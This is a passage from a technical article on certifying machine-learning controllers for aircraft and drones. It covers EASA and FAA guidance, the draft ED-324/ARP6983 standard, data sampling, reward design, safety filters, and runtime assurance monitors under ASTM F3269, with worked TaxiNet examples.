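The second V is necessary because the model installed on the aircraft may differ from the trained one. Developers often shrink a network by storing its numbers with fewer digits. If the output uses 8 bits to cover positions from −10 m to 10 m, each step is about 0.08 m, so rounding the final estimate adds a harmless error of at most 0.04 m. But rounding inside a 24-layer network can make the estimates for some images much less accurate, and developers can identify those images only by testing the converted network.

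EASA accepts that no applicant can check every possible input. According to mefby's summary, EASA treats the operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability: the applicant shows that an output arose within declared conditions instead of tracing it to a rule. This is weaker than traceability. The runway intersection where TaxiNet veered off was within its testers' written domain, so an image being inside the domain is little evidence that the estimate is right. The proxy is only as good as the evidence about errors throughout the domain, including in places the developer didn't think to list.

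### Data, generalisation and the research projects

The hardest part of learning assurance is showing that a network will do as well on new images as on those already tested, a property called generalisation. EASA managed a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to look for practical methods. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announces the project's final report, names Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis as the consortium. The consortium studied generalisation, whether data are complete and representative, and robustness to disturbed inputs.

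A calculation shows why generalisation is difficult to establish from training results alone. The small TaxiNet network of Julian and colleagues has about 750 weights. If each takes 32 bits, training selects one of 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. A standard statistical bound has to allow for every network that training could have selected. To show with 99% confidence that the true error rate is no more than 0.01 above the rate on the training images, the developer needs

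n = (24,000 × ln 2 + ln 100) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 83 million independent images

If the developer freezes the network before testing it on fresh images, the 24,000 ln 2 term disappears and about 23,000 images are enough. That figure no longer applies if the developer adjusts the network after seeing the results and tests it again on the same images, because those images have then influenced the choice of network.

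Even the smaller number holds only if the images are independent. Ten minutes of video at ten frames a second contains 6,000 images, all from one time of day and perhaps one runway. A developer could therefore easily meet a requirement that counts only images without learning much. Counting runways, times of day and weather conditions would be more informative but would make data collection far more expensive.

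EASA also worked with Collins Aerospace on ForMuLA, a project that considered formal methods, or mathematical proof, as evidence for learning assurance in its 2023 report. Its main example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. An engineer can state useful properties for such a network, such as that its estimate should not jump when a sensor reading changes slightly. Stating a similar property for a network that processes camera images is harder, because a shadow across the centreline is a very different disturbance from a small change to every pixel.

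### A reinforcement-learning policy and its simulator

Learning assurance relies heavily on labelled data, which reinforcement learning doesn't use. An auditor therefore has no fixed set of images to inspect and no record of the correct action for each image.

Ribeiro and co-workers at TU Delft, who propose guidelines for certifying reinforcement learning in aviation, argue that a trained policy's actions are often unpredictable because it learns them only by interacting with its environment. They add that deep networks make certification harder because each action depends on a combination of many weights that people struggle to interpret. This difficulty applies equally to TaxiNet's supervised network, but learning through interaction is specific to reinforcement learning. It makes the simulator part of the evidence, because any error in the simulator can shape the policy.

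According to mefby's summary of Proposed Issue 03, the applicant has to show that training scenarios, like training data, are correct, complete and representative. For a policy trained in a simulator, this would mean showing that the scenarios cover the operating domain and that the simulator reproduces the vehicle and its sensors well enough within that domain. It would also be reasonable to ask for evidence that the reward reflects the safety requirement, since the reward guides training as labels do in supervised learning.

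The simulator needs its own validation because leaving out even a small physical error can change the result. Suppose the real aircraft's nosewheel points 1° to one side of where the controller commands it. With TaxiNet's steering law and perfect estimates, the aircraft stops turning only when the law commands −1°, which happens at 1/0.74, or 1.35 m, from the centreline. This is 0.15 m inside Boeing's limit. A simulator with a perfectly aligned wheel would show no offset. A trained policy might handle the misalignment better or worse than the handwritten law, but the developer could not learn which from any number of runs in that simulator.

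The reward can also conflict with the requirement. One policy might always stay 0.5 m from the centreline, while another stays exactly on it in 99 runs out of 100 and ends up 12 m away in the remaining run. If the reward penalises average distance, the second policy scores better (0.12 m against 0.5 m), and an auditor who saw only the final scores would prefer it even though it leaves the pavement once in every hundred runs.

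EASA proposes that an AI-based development tool may not need qualification, a formal check of its fitness, if people fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The network that Katz and colleagues trained to generate runway images would seem to need qualification, because their guarantees cover only the images it can produce and nobody can check all of them.

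### Credit for preventing accidents

Safety assessments normally count only the harm a system can do by failing. Under the proposed Issue 03, a system would also get some credit for the harm it prevents. According to mefby, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, could not lower the level below a set minimum, and would need approval from a dedicated EASA board.

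If crews sometimes miss No Entry signs, delaying a useful detector for years while its developer gathers more evidence also leaves aircraft less safe than they could be. A strict assurance process can keep out an imperfect system that is better than none.

The net effect is difficult to measure. Suppose serious taxiing accidents of some type happen once per million hours, and a system prevents 90% of them. It saves 9 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, so its own failures must cause fewer than that, assuming equal severity. A system at assurance level B normally has a failure limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which leaves a clear benefit. If the credit moved the system to level C and also raised the failure limit to 10⁻⁵, the system could cause about eleven times as many accidents as it prevented. The credit therefore makes sense only if it relaxes the rigour of development without changing the failure limit.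 An applicant would then have to demonstrate the same failure rate with less development evidence, which may be hard for a network.

The baseline also needs care. The accidents the system would prevent are rare, so estimates of their frequency are uncertain, and a developer has an incentive to choose a period or group of airports with a poor record.

Proposed Issue 03 would also let developers collect service experience in "shadow operations". For a taxiing system, this could mean that the network processes real images while a pilot steers. This exposes the network to real weather and worn paint at little risk, but the pilot keeps the aircraft near the centreline, where the network is most accurate. Months of good results could therefore include almost no images from the positions where Boeing's network did worst, and none of the drift that the network's errors would cause if it were steering.

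### The industry standard

Both regulators expect to use a standard that EUROCAE and SAE International are writing together, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They had not published it by October 2026. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists a draft with a target of 31 December.

According to the August 2025 slides, the first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning in which the model stops changing before it enters service, and only up to assurance level C. Developers still have to do the functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. The first issue will apply to both crewed and uncrewed aircraft but leave out information security and human factors.

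The standard will not cover reinforcement learning until a second issue. EUROCAE plans a separate report on what the standard would need to cover it, with a target date of 30 June 2027, so a usable standard for policies trained this way is probably some years away.

The central idea is the machine learning constituent, a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, which developers assure as a single unit. In the smaller version of TaxiNet, the constituent would include the code that crops and shrinks the image as well as the network, because a bug that shifts the crop to one side could spoil every estimate without changing the network's weights. The steering law would stay outside the constituent and could be assured under DO-178C.

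The committee presents the restrictions as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, but they also make the standard less useful for some of the systems that most need one. TaxiNet's steering function is level C, and so within the standard's limit, if an excursion counts as a major failure, but it is level B and above the limit if removing the pilot raises the severity to hazardous. The proposed credit for net safety benefit might lower such a function from B to C. It isn't clear that the standard would then apply, because in the slides the limit depends on the outcome of the hazard assessment.

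The committee writes in the slides that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is true only if the thresholds limit how long errors last as well as how often they occur. Otherwise, a network could pass the standard's tests and still steer badly.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* argues that DO-178C is already enough for functions at level D. If so, developers of those functions may not need to wait for the new standard, which would matter most at level C.

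### Objections from both directions

SAE's first ballot on the draft standard ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026. The number of comments alone doesn't show whether members wanted more rigour or less.

EASA observes in Issue 02 that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI instead of machine learning. This may be good for safety if an explicit set of rules can do the job. Knowledge-based AI is less attractive for reading a taxiway from camera images, because engineers have found that task very hard to describe in rules.

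EASA responds to such concerns with proportionality, asking for more evidence as the risk and the reliance on the system grow. Under Proposed Issue 03, the initial analysis of the application and its safety, security and ethical effects must be complete in every case, while the depth of the other work varies. This helps the developer of a minor advisory function much more than the developer of a steering function, who needs the evidence that is hard to produce because failures matter.

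### The FAA's learned and learning systems

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a non-binding plan to work within the existing aviation framework, start with lower-risk uses, and rely on industry standards where possible. Its main technical distinction is between *learned* AI, which stops changing before it enters service, and *learning* AI, which keeps adapting while it operates.

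Whether a network keeps learning in service matters because a test result describes the version that engineers tested. If TaxiNet's weights are frozen, the network that passed is still the one running on the thousandth flight. If it updates itself using images from each flight, a week of unusual shadows could change its output for a clear centreline. Assuring it would then require proving something about every network it might become, or limiting the effect of the updates.

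A frozen network still needs updates. When a developer retrains TaxiNet with images taken at dawn, training can change every weight, including those that worked well at noon. The developer therefore can't assume that earlier test results still hold and would have to repeat most of the tests.

The FAA's distinction does not depend on the training method. A reinforcement-learning policy that a developer trains in simulation and then freezes is a learned system in the FAA's terms. It still falls outside the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983, which requires supervised training as well as a fixed model. No agreed standard covers such a policy, though a developer could easily read the FAA's distinction as permitting it.

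EASA therefore classifies systems by who has authority, whereas the FAA classifies them by whether they are still changing. A frozen policy that flies a drone with nobody watching is at EASA's highest level but in the FAA's easier group. EASA also writes about human-AI "teaming", whereas the FAA warns in its roadmap against describing AI as if it were a person. EASA gives applicants more detail and earlier warning, but its documents are long and may change before they become rules. The FAA gives companies more freedom to propose their own methods, but they find out later whether those methods are acceptable.

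There is little sign that the gap in US policy has closed. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both regulators as still developing guidance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), in the US transport department's repository, is the final report of a three-year project. It evaluates existing verification and validation methods and notes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently. As a research report, it creates no new means of compliance.

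### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

Developers are most likely to want a learned controller that works without a person watching for long-distance drone flights. In Europe, the operator can use the SORA assessment, and EASA's AI framework would add requirements specific to learning. The framework lists drone manufacturers among the affected parties.

Current US rules for small drones, Part 107, require someone to keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108 to make flights beyond visual line of sight routine. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) flying at or below 400 feet. Manufacturers would declare that their designs meet standards the FAA has accepted, rather than obtain the type certificate that conventional aircraft require.

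Under this arrangement, the requirements for a learned function depend largely on which standards are accepted. ED-324/ARP6983 covers uncrewed aircraft, so it could be a candidate for a network that detects obstacles, but not for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A developer could also consider ASTM F3269, a standard for monitoring a complex function and overriding it when necessary. A declaration relies more on the manufacturer's own judgement than a full certification does, so vague standards for learned functions are a larger risk.

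### What an applicant has to show

| What the applicant shows | To whom | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system meets the general safety rules, including the single-failure rule | EASA or FAA | Binding |
| The conventional software follows DO-178C or an acceptable alternative | EASA or FAA | Accepted method, not compulsory |
| Data, supervised training and the resulting model are fit for use at AI Levels 1 and 2 | EASA | Guidance in Issue 02 and proposed in NPA 2025-07; binding on a project if EASA makes it a special condition |
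| The scenarios used to train a reinforcement-learning policy are correct, complete and representative | EASA | Draft guidance in Proposed Issue 03 |
| A Level 3 system has effective remote or delegated oversight | EASA | Draft guidance in Proposed Issue 03 |
| The system prevents more harm than it causes, if the applicant wants a lower assurance level | EASA's proposed board | Optional, draft guidance |
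| A frozen, supervised model meets ED-324/ARP6983, up to level C | EASA or FAA, if they accept the standard | Unpublished draft |
| The model is frozen, or the applicant can assure its later changes | FAA | Distinction made in the 2024 roadmap, with no specific rule |
| A European drone flight meets its SORA assurance level | National aviation authority | Accepted method for flights that need authorisation |
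| A US drone for flights beyond visual line of sight meets accepted standards | FAA, by the manufacturer's declaration | Terms of the August 2025 proposal for Part 108 |

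## Training a controller that can be assured

Much of the evidence for a learned controller depends on choices developers make before and during training. For a perception network, the main choice is which images to collect and which to hold back for testing. For a policy, it is whether training treats safety as part of the score, as a limit on an average, or as a restriction on which actions the policy can ever take.

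### Sampling images across the operating domain

Boeing's training images came mainly from near the centreline, where the aircraft stays during ordinary taxiing. In a simulator, the developer can place the aircraft anywhere, so it makes sense to divide each attribute of the operational design domain into bands and draw images from every band.

The number of combinations grows quickly with each added variable. Suppose the developer uses 12 hours of the day, 6 cloud types, 5 levels of rain, 8 bands of distance from the centreline and 6 bands of heading error. That gives 17,280 combinations, a few of them physically impossible. If 10,000 images fall uniformly at random across them, about 56% of the combinations get no image.

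A less demanding target is to cover every pair of values, such as each hour with each distance band. This requires at least 96 images and would include low sun on a wet surface, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. One image per pair is also far too few to estimate an error rate.

Counting images reveals gaps only in the attributes someone listed. To find other gaps, developers can plot the network's errors against anything the simulator records, such as distance along the runway. Such a plot would have shown the errors at the intersection where TaxiNet veered off. Developers could then collect more images there and add intersections to the domain table.

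### Keeping the test images apart

Test images are useful only if they had no influence on the network, and splitting video frames at random does not ensure this. At 5 m/s and ten frames a second, neighbouring frames are taken half a metre apart. If a random 20% of frames go into the test set, about 96% of them have an immediate neighbour in the rest of the video. The network can then score well because the test frames are nearly identical to those used to develop it. Splitting by flight, day or runway avoids this, and holding back whole runways is best if the network is meant to work on new ones.

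Developers can also spoil a test set by using it to choose between networks. Suppose 20 candidates are each wrong on 10% of images, and their mistakes are unrelated. On 1,000 test images, the luckiest will typically get only about 8.2% wrong. Developers need a separate tuning set for this choice. They can add images that the network failed on in simulation to the training set, but they can't then use those images for testing.

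### Why a reward is not a safety requirement

Suppose a delivery drone earns 100 points minus its flight time in seconds, or loses 1,000 points if it crashes. Flying around a pair of buildings takes 60 seconds and never causes a crash. Flying through the gap between them takes 45 seconds but causes a crash on one flight in 500. The expected rewards are:

Around the buildings: 100 − 60 = 40

Through the gap: 0.998 × 55 − 0.002 × 1,000 = 52.9

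Training therefore favours the gap. The crash penalty would have to exceed about 7,400 points to reverse this. If the gap caused only one crash in 100,000 flights, the penalty would have to be about 1.5 million points. At that rate, training might well finish before a single crash occurred, and the penalty would then have no effect on the policy.

Discounting can weaken the penalty further. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a crash ten seconds (500 steps) ahead counts for only 0.7% of its nominal penalty.

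### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning separates safety from the reward by giving each step a cost c as well as a reward r:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

E means the expected value, γ is the discount factor and d is the cost budget. The cost might be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. After each round of training, they set λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where C is the measured cost and η controls how fast λ changes. Designers no longer have to guess the penalty weight, but *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) notes that these methods can overshoot the budget and oscillate. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead restricts each policy update to try to keep the policy within the budget.

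A policy can satisfy the constraint and still crash as often as the limit d allows. Ignoring discounting, if the delivery drone may crash once in 1,000 flights, it can fly through the gap half the time and still comply. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also objects that a bound on expected cost permits rare catastrophic failures. Setting d to zero removes this allowance in theory, but the algorithm estimates the cost from a limited number of flights, and even if none of them crashes, the true crash rate could be very small rather than zero.

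A brief collision may add little to a cost summed over a whole flight, so the quadrotor navigation paper uses a constraint that gives most weight to the flight's worst moments.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares several approaches on a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop while staying below a 3 m ceiling, but the loop peaked at 3.5 m, so perfect tracking would break the limit. Each method was trained ten times, and each resulting policy was flown 1,000 times. In the table, SAC is soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

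| Method | Flights that stayed below the ceiling | Typical position error | Worst height above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 0.004 m |
| SAC, Lagrangian constraint | 58.6% | 1.94 m | 1.79 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 m | 2.41 m |
| Barrier-function filter | 100% | 3.71 m | 0 |
| Predictive shield | 100% | 1.99 m | 0 |
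| Projection layer, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m | 0 |
| Projection layer, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m | 0 |

The constrained methods did worse than a simple high penalty on both safety and tracking. This may overstate their weakness, because the researchers were testing them against their own method, the projection layer, and results varied widely between training runs. Even so, a developer could not rely on the stated constraint to hold. The high penalty nearly eliminated violations, but about one in 1,000 flights is still far too many for a serious failure condition.

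### Training with a safety filter in place

A safety filter replaces a proposed action a in state s with φ(s, a), a nearby action that keeps the vehicle in its safe set. With the filter in place during training, the policy learns from the consequences of the filtered action:

maximise E[Σ γᵗr(sₜ, φ(sₜ, aₜ))]

The safety requirement is no longer an average. The probability of never entering a failure state must be exactly 1.

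Oh and colleagues prove that training with the filter need not reduce the final performance. A perfect filter blocks an action only when the action would take the vehicle out of the largest possible safe set. With such a filter, every training run stays safe, and the best policy found does as well as the best safe policy overall, provided the same filter stays on in service. They also assume that every run starts in that set and that neither the environment nor the reward rule changes over time.

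The experiments used a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal or circle quickly without hitting obstacles or walls. Across five training runs per task, a filter that checked whether the robot could still reach a safe stop allowed no violations. A filter based on a learned estimate of safety allowed some, though fewer than CPO or ordinary SAC. Both filtered policies matched or beat those baselines on reward. The stopping check worked because a stationary robot is safe in these tasks. An aeroplane in flight would need a different safe state to return to, such as a holding pattern in clear airspace.

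The projection layer in the table is also a filter. It chooses the action u closest to the policy's proposal π(x):

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² subject to u ∈ K(x)

K(x) is the set of actions after which a backup policy can still return the quadrotor to a small region where a proven controller can hold it. The guarantee requires an exact, deterministic model of the vehicle, a starting state from which the backup policy can recover, and frequent enough control updates. Yun and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and left uncertain dynamics and perception-based constraints to future work.

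Adding the safety filter only after training kept every flight safe but made tracking 41–45% worse. A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, which can make the vehicle jerk back and forth. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reduces this problem by subtracting α‖a − φ(s, a)‖² from the reward, where a is the proposed action, φ(s, a) is the filtered action and α sets the size of the penalty. This penalises the policy for each correction, before any limit is broken. The paper also starts each training run from a state that the filter can certify as safe. Its experiments used both simulation and a small real quadrotor.

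Training with a filter can also make the policy depend on it. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training, none of the flights stayed safe. An applicant therefore can't count the policy and its filter as two independent protections. The safety claim has to rest on the filter alone, and engineers have to assure the filter to the level that claim requires.

Some corrections also make the vehicle follow its path less accurately. *CALOS* (2026) compares safety layers for quadrotor policies. On unfamiliar trajectories, two alternative designs had average sideways errors of 0.24 to 0.57 m, compared with about 0.17 m for a standard policy. The proposed layer had average errors of 0.04 to 0.11 m. These figures measure tracking accuracy, not how often each design broke a safety limit.

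### Choosing only among proven control laws

Developers can avoid correcting a policy's actions by giving it only safe ones to choose from. They first prove that each control law in a small library is safe, and the policy then learns when to use each one. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, tested this on a simulated quadrotor flying to a hover. They observed no violations in 40 flights with each selection method, including random selection.

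The proof in that paper has a gap because it certifies each law separately. Suppose law 1 changes a pair of errors (x, y) to (2y, 0), and law 2 changes the pair to (0, 2x). Either law alone removes any error within two steps. But alternating them turns (0, 1) into (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), with the error doubling at each step.

In a later paper, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, fix this by requiring one certificate for all the laws. They measure the tracking error z by a single number, V(z) = zᵀPz, and look for matrices P and Q, both positive definite, such that

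AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q for every law i

where Aᵢ describes how the error changes under law i. Every law then reduces V, apart from a bounded disturbance caused by the moving target. If V starts below a suitable limit, it stays there regardless of how the policy switches, including during training.

The library contained 81 laws. The learned policy reduced the typical hover error slightly, from 13.3 mm when always using the middle law to 10.9 mm, and both were safe in every normal test. In a 2 m/s wind, the learned policy reached its target on time in 82% of flights, while the fixed middle law did so in every flight.

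The certificate holds only for an exact model with no delay and no motor at its limit. It bounds only the tracking error, so it does not cover obstacles on the planned path. In simulation with a 60 ms sensing delay, the certified library remained safe on every flight, while a library without a shared certificate was safe on only 2%. At 100 ms, no policy was safe. The difference at 60 ms may be due to the second library's wider range of control strengths rather than the missing certificate, because stronger corrections usually tolerate delay less well.

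A certified library would not fix TaxiNet's main weakness either, because switching between steering laws does not correct a constant error in the network's estimate.

### Varying the simulator during training

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for differences between the simulator and the real vehicle. Before each training run, the simulator draws new values for properties such as mass, drag, sensor noise and delay. Training then looks for the policy with the best average performance across them:

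maximise E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is the set of drawn values and J is the expected reward of policy π with those values. A policy trained this way can't rely on one exact mass or delay, which often makes it more robust on a real vehicle.

This is still an average, so it has the same weakness as the delivery drone's reward. If four properties vary independently and evenly, only one run in 10,000 has all four in their worst tenth. A policy can do badly in those runs with almost no effect on its score. Developers can draw difficult combinations more often, but they first have to know which ones are difficult.

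Randomisation also gives no guarantee beyond the chosen ranges. The limit can be abrupt. In delay tests by Tsai and colleagues, the same certified library produced no unsafe flights at 60 ms and no safe ones at 100 ms. Effects missing from the simulator are harder to deal with. Varying mass and drag does not prepare a taxiing policy for a misaligned nosewheel, and keeping mass constant during each run does not represent a load that shifts in flight.

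### From the trained model to the flight computer

When training ends, developers freeze the weights and record them with an exact description of the network's operations. Engineers must then show that the flight computer calculates the same function, or one close enough that the earlier test results remain valid. Even the order of additions can change a result slightly, because the computer rounds after each one.

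Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose reserving part of the error allowance for these differences. Let R be the largest acceptable error, and let f₁ and f₂ be the trained and installed models. The engineer finds a reserve g and a tolerance ε such that:

if error(f₁) ≤ R − g and |f₁ − f₂| ≤ ε for every test input, then error(f₂) ≤ R

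For worst-case error, g equals ε. If a TaxiNet estimate must be within 1 m of the true value and the trained network's worst test error is 0.8 m, the installed version's estimates may differ from the trained network's by up to 0.2 m. Engineers can check that difference without knowing the aircraft's true position.

The researchers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, applied this to one network that estimates a helicopter's weight and another that estimates the loads on it. The strictest tolerances were 0.008 and 0.015, and the largest difference on an embedded processor was about 0.0000007 for either network. Standard 16-bit floating-point numbers also passed for both networks, but 12-bit integers failed. The tools could not generate code for the weight estimator's recurrent layers, so the team rebuilt that network by hand, a step that needs its own checks.

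Their comparison covers only the 4,288 and 2,000 test samples, and they leave a proof for other inputs to future work. Neither network controls an aircraft. A policy that selects the highest-scoring control law could switch laws after a tiny rounding change. If the laws share a certificate, the switch would not affect the safety proof, but an uncertified policy has no such protection. The installed code must also run fast enough, because calculation time adds to the control delay even when every output is correct.

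## Adding a monitor and a backup controller

Training can make a learned controller fail less often, but it can't show that no failures remain. Runtime assurance therefore limits the effects of any remaining failures. While the aircraft operates, a monitor checks the learned controller, and a simpler backup controller takes over before the aircraft leaves safe limits. The safety argument then depends mostly on the monitor and the backup, which engineers can usually develop by conventional methods.

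### Propose, check, take over

One cycle of the system runs as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor reads the vehicle's state from trusted sensors and works out whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe after that action.
3. If it could, a switch passes the action to the vehicle. Otherwise the switch passes on the backup's command.
4. When the vehicle is well inside its limits again, the monitor may return control to the learned controller.

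Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, Seto and co-workers used the name in 1998, and Sha applied the architecture to aircraft in 2001. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems without putting them at risk. The backup can be slow and clumsy, since it only has to keep the vehicle safe.

The monitor and backup also have to keep working when the learned controller's software crashes. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran the learned controller on the same chip as the monitor and backup, but separated them with a hypervisor, software that stops one program from disturbing another's memory or timing. If the learned controller's command arrives late, the switch can use the backup's. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum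 and a small rover, and the backup prevented faults caused by the learned controller.

### The safe set and the switching rule

A safe set contains the states from which the vehicle can still be kept safe for all later time. A Simplex monitor needs a narrower version, tied to the backup it actually has:

S = all states from which this backup keeps the vehicle within its limits from then on

The switching rule therefore lets the learned controller act until the next check only if every state the vehicle could reach by then lies in S. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while the vehicle is still in S. A vehicle that starts in S thus never leaves its limits, whatever the learned controller does. This guarantee depends on the monitor having the vehicle's true state and on the vehicle model being correct.

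For a taxiing aircraft, the simplest backup centres the nosewheel and brakes. Suppose the aircraft moves at 5 m/s with a fixed heading error of 5°, the brakes take effect 0.5 s after the monitor detects a problem, and they slow the aircraft at 1 m/s². Then:

Distance rolled = 5 × 0.5 + 5² / (2 × 1) = 2.5 + 12.5 = 15 m

Sideways drift = 15 × sin 5° = 1.3 m

The monitor has to act while at least 1.3 m of margin remains. On the runway from the earlier example, the outer wheel leaves the pavement when the aircraft's centre is 8.2 m from the centreline. If positive values are to the right, the monitor must brake for the right-hand edge when p + 15 sin θ reaches 8.2. A matching rule covers the left-hand edge.

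| Heading error, pointing outwards | Drift while stopping | Latest position at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 m | 8.2 m |
| 5° | 1.3 m | 6.9 m |
| 10° | 2.6 m | 5.6 m |
| 20° | 5.1 m | 3.1 m |

Speed matters even more than heading. At 10 m/s the aircraft needs 55 m to stop and drifts 4.8 m at the same 5°.

This monitor can protect the edge of the pavement, but it is nearly useless for enforcing Boeing's 1.5 m requirement, which the network has to meet by itself. At a heading error of 5°, the monitor would have to brake when the aircraft was 0.2 m from the centreline. Above about 5.7°, even an aircraft exactly on the centreline would exceed 1.5 m before it stopped.

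The calculation also assumes the heading stays fixed, whereas a faulty network may keep steering during the half-second delay. If it holds the nosewheel at 10° outwards, the heading error doubles to about 10° before the brakes work, and the aircraft drifts 2.5 m in total. If the backup controller brakes without centring the wheel, the aircraft keeps turning and drifts 5.1 m. A designer therefore has to set the threshold for the worst steering command the network can send.

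Calculating S is harder for more complicated vehicles and backup controllers. If engineers make S too large, the monitor acts too late; if they make it too small, the monitor interrupts the learned controller unnecessarily. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce these unnecessary interruptions for a path-following robot, whose equations for sideways and heading error match TaxiNet's on a straight path. They do the demanding calculations in advance for separate ranges of conditions, and the robot combines the results that apply to its current conditions. Its checks took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, under a tenth of the control period.

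### Correcting the action instead of replacing it

Instead of handing control to a backup, the system can use a safety filter like those in the previous section. One common type relies on a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. If the learned controller proposes action u_L, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly, so most actions pass unchanged. At the boundary h is zero, so the action must not reduce it further. The condition guarantees that h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), which is always positive. Engineers call such an h a control barrier function.

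For the taxiing aircraft, h can be the margin that would remain after an emergency stop:

h = 8.2 − p − 15 sin θ

At 5 m/s the heading changes at a rate of tan φ, so the condition becomes a limit on the steering angle:

tan φ ≤ (αh − 5 sin θ) / (15 cos θ)

With α = 0.5 per second and a heading error of 5° to the right, the filter allows the following:

| Position right of centreline | Margin h | Furthest right the wheel may point |
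|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 3.9 m | 5.8° |
| 5.0 m | 1.9 m | 2.0° |
| 6.0 m | 0.9 m | 0.0° |
| 6.5 m | 0.4 m | −0.9° (to the left) |
| 6.9 m | 0.0 m | −1.7° (to the left) |

If the network outputs a command of 3° to the right, the filter passes it unchanged at 3 m but replaces it with 0° at 6 m. The aircraft keeps taxiing, whereas the braking backup would eventually have stopped it near the edge, still pointed toward the grass.

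Jäger and colleagues point out that the minimisation has no solution if the required action exceeds what the vehicle can do or if two constraints conflict. For example, a truck on the left and the pavement edge on the right may each rule out the only steering that the other allows. For vehicles with more complicated dynamics, the computer may also fail to finish the calculation in time. A designer needs a rule for those cases, and braking is an obvious choice on the ground.

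### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM International, a standards body, first published F3269 in 2017 as a way to use functions that developers cannot assure by normal means. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its authors wrote it for drones, but say it may also suit aspects of crewed aircraft. It names five parts:

| Part | Job | Example for taxiing |
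|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the work, without full assurance | Camera, network and steering law |
| Input manager | Checks data before the assured parts use it | Compares satellite position with speed and heading |
| Safety monitor | Detects when the system nears its limits and selects who controls it | The rule p + 15 sin θ < 8.2 |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one command | Software between the controllers and the nosewheel |
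| Recovery function | Keeps the system within its limits | Centre the nosewheel and brake |

The standard separates the *predefined bounds*, which the system must never cross, from the *trigger threshold*, at which the recovery function takes over. In the taxiing example, the bounds are at 8.2 m, and the trigger threshold is at 6.9 m when the heading error is 5°. If the aircraft crosses the bounds, the runtime assurance system has failed, even if every part worked as designed.

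Designers must account for all the delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control changes hands, and detect failures in the monitor and backup themselves. They must also calculate the coverage, meaning the operating points at which the protection works:

coverage = (points where some recovery function works) ∩ (points where some monitor works)

Suppose braking is a safe recovery on taxiways but not on a runway in use, and the satellite-based monitor works everywhere except beside tall buildings. The coverage then includes only taxiways away from tall buildings, and the standard forbids using the system anywhere else. This could exclude the runways where researchers have mostly tested TaxiNet.

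Some of the standard's most important provisions are only recommendations. Designers "should" set an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent frequent switching, and they "should not" use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. A developer could therefore comply with the standard while using a poorly designed network, although a regulator could still object.

The monitor, switch and recovery function need the assurance level set by the safety assessment. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 edition, explain that this is the level the complex function would have needed. If steering is a level B function, the monitor and brakes must meet level B. Runtime assurance moves the strict development work to simpler parts, where engineers know how to do it.

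### A monitor that shares the camera

A monitor can only detect errors that show up in the data it receives. If it applies the rule p + 15 sin θ < 8.2 to the network's own estimates, a constant error of 9 m could take the aircraft off the pavement undetected, because the steering law drives the estimate to zero.

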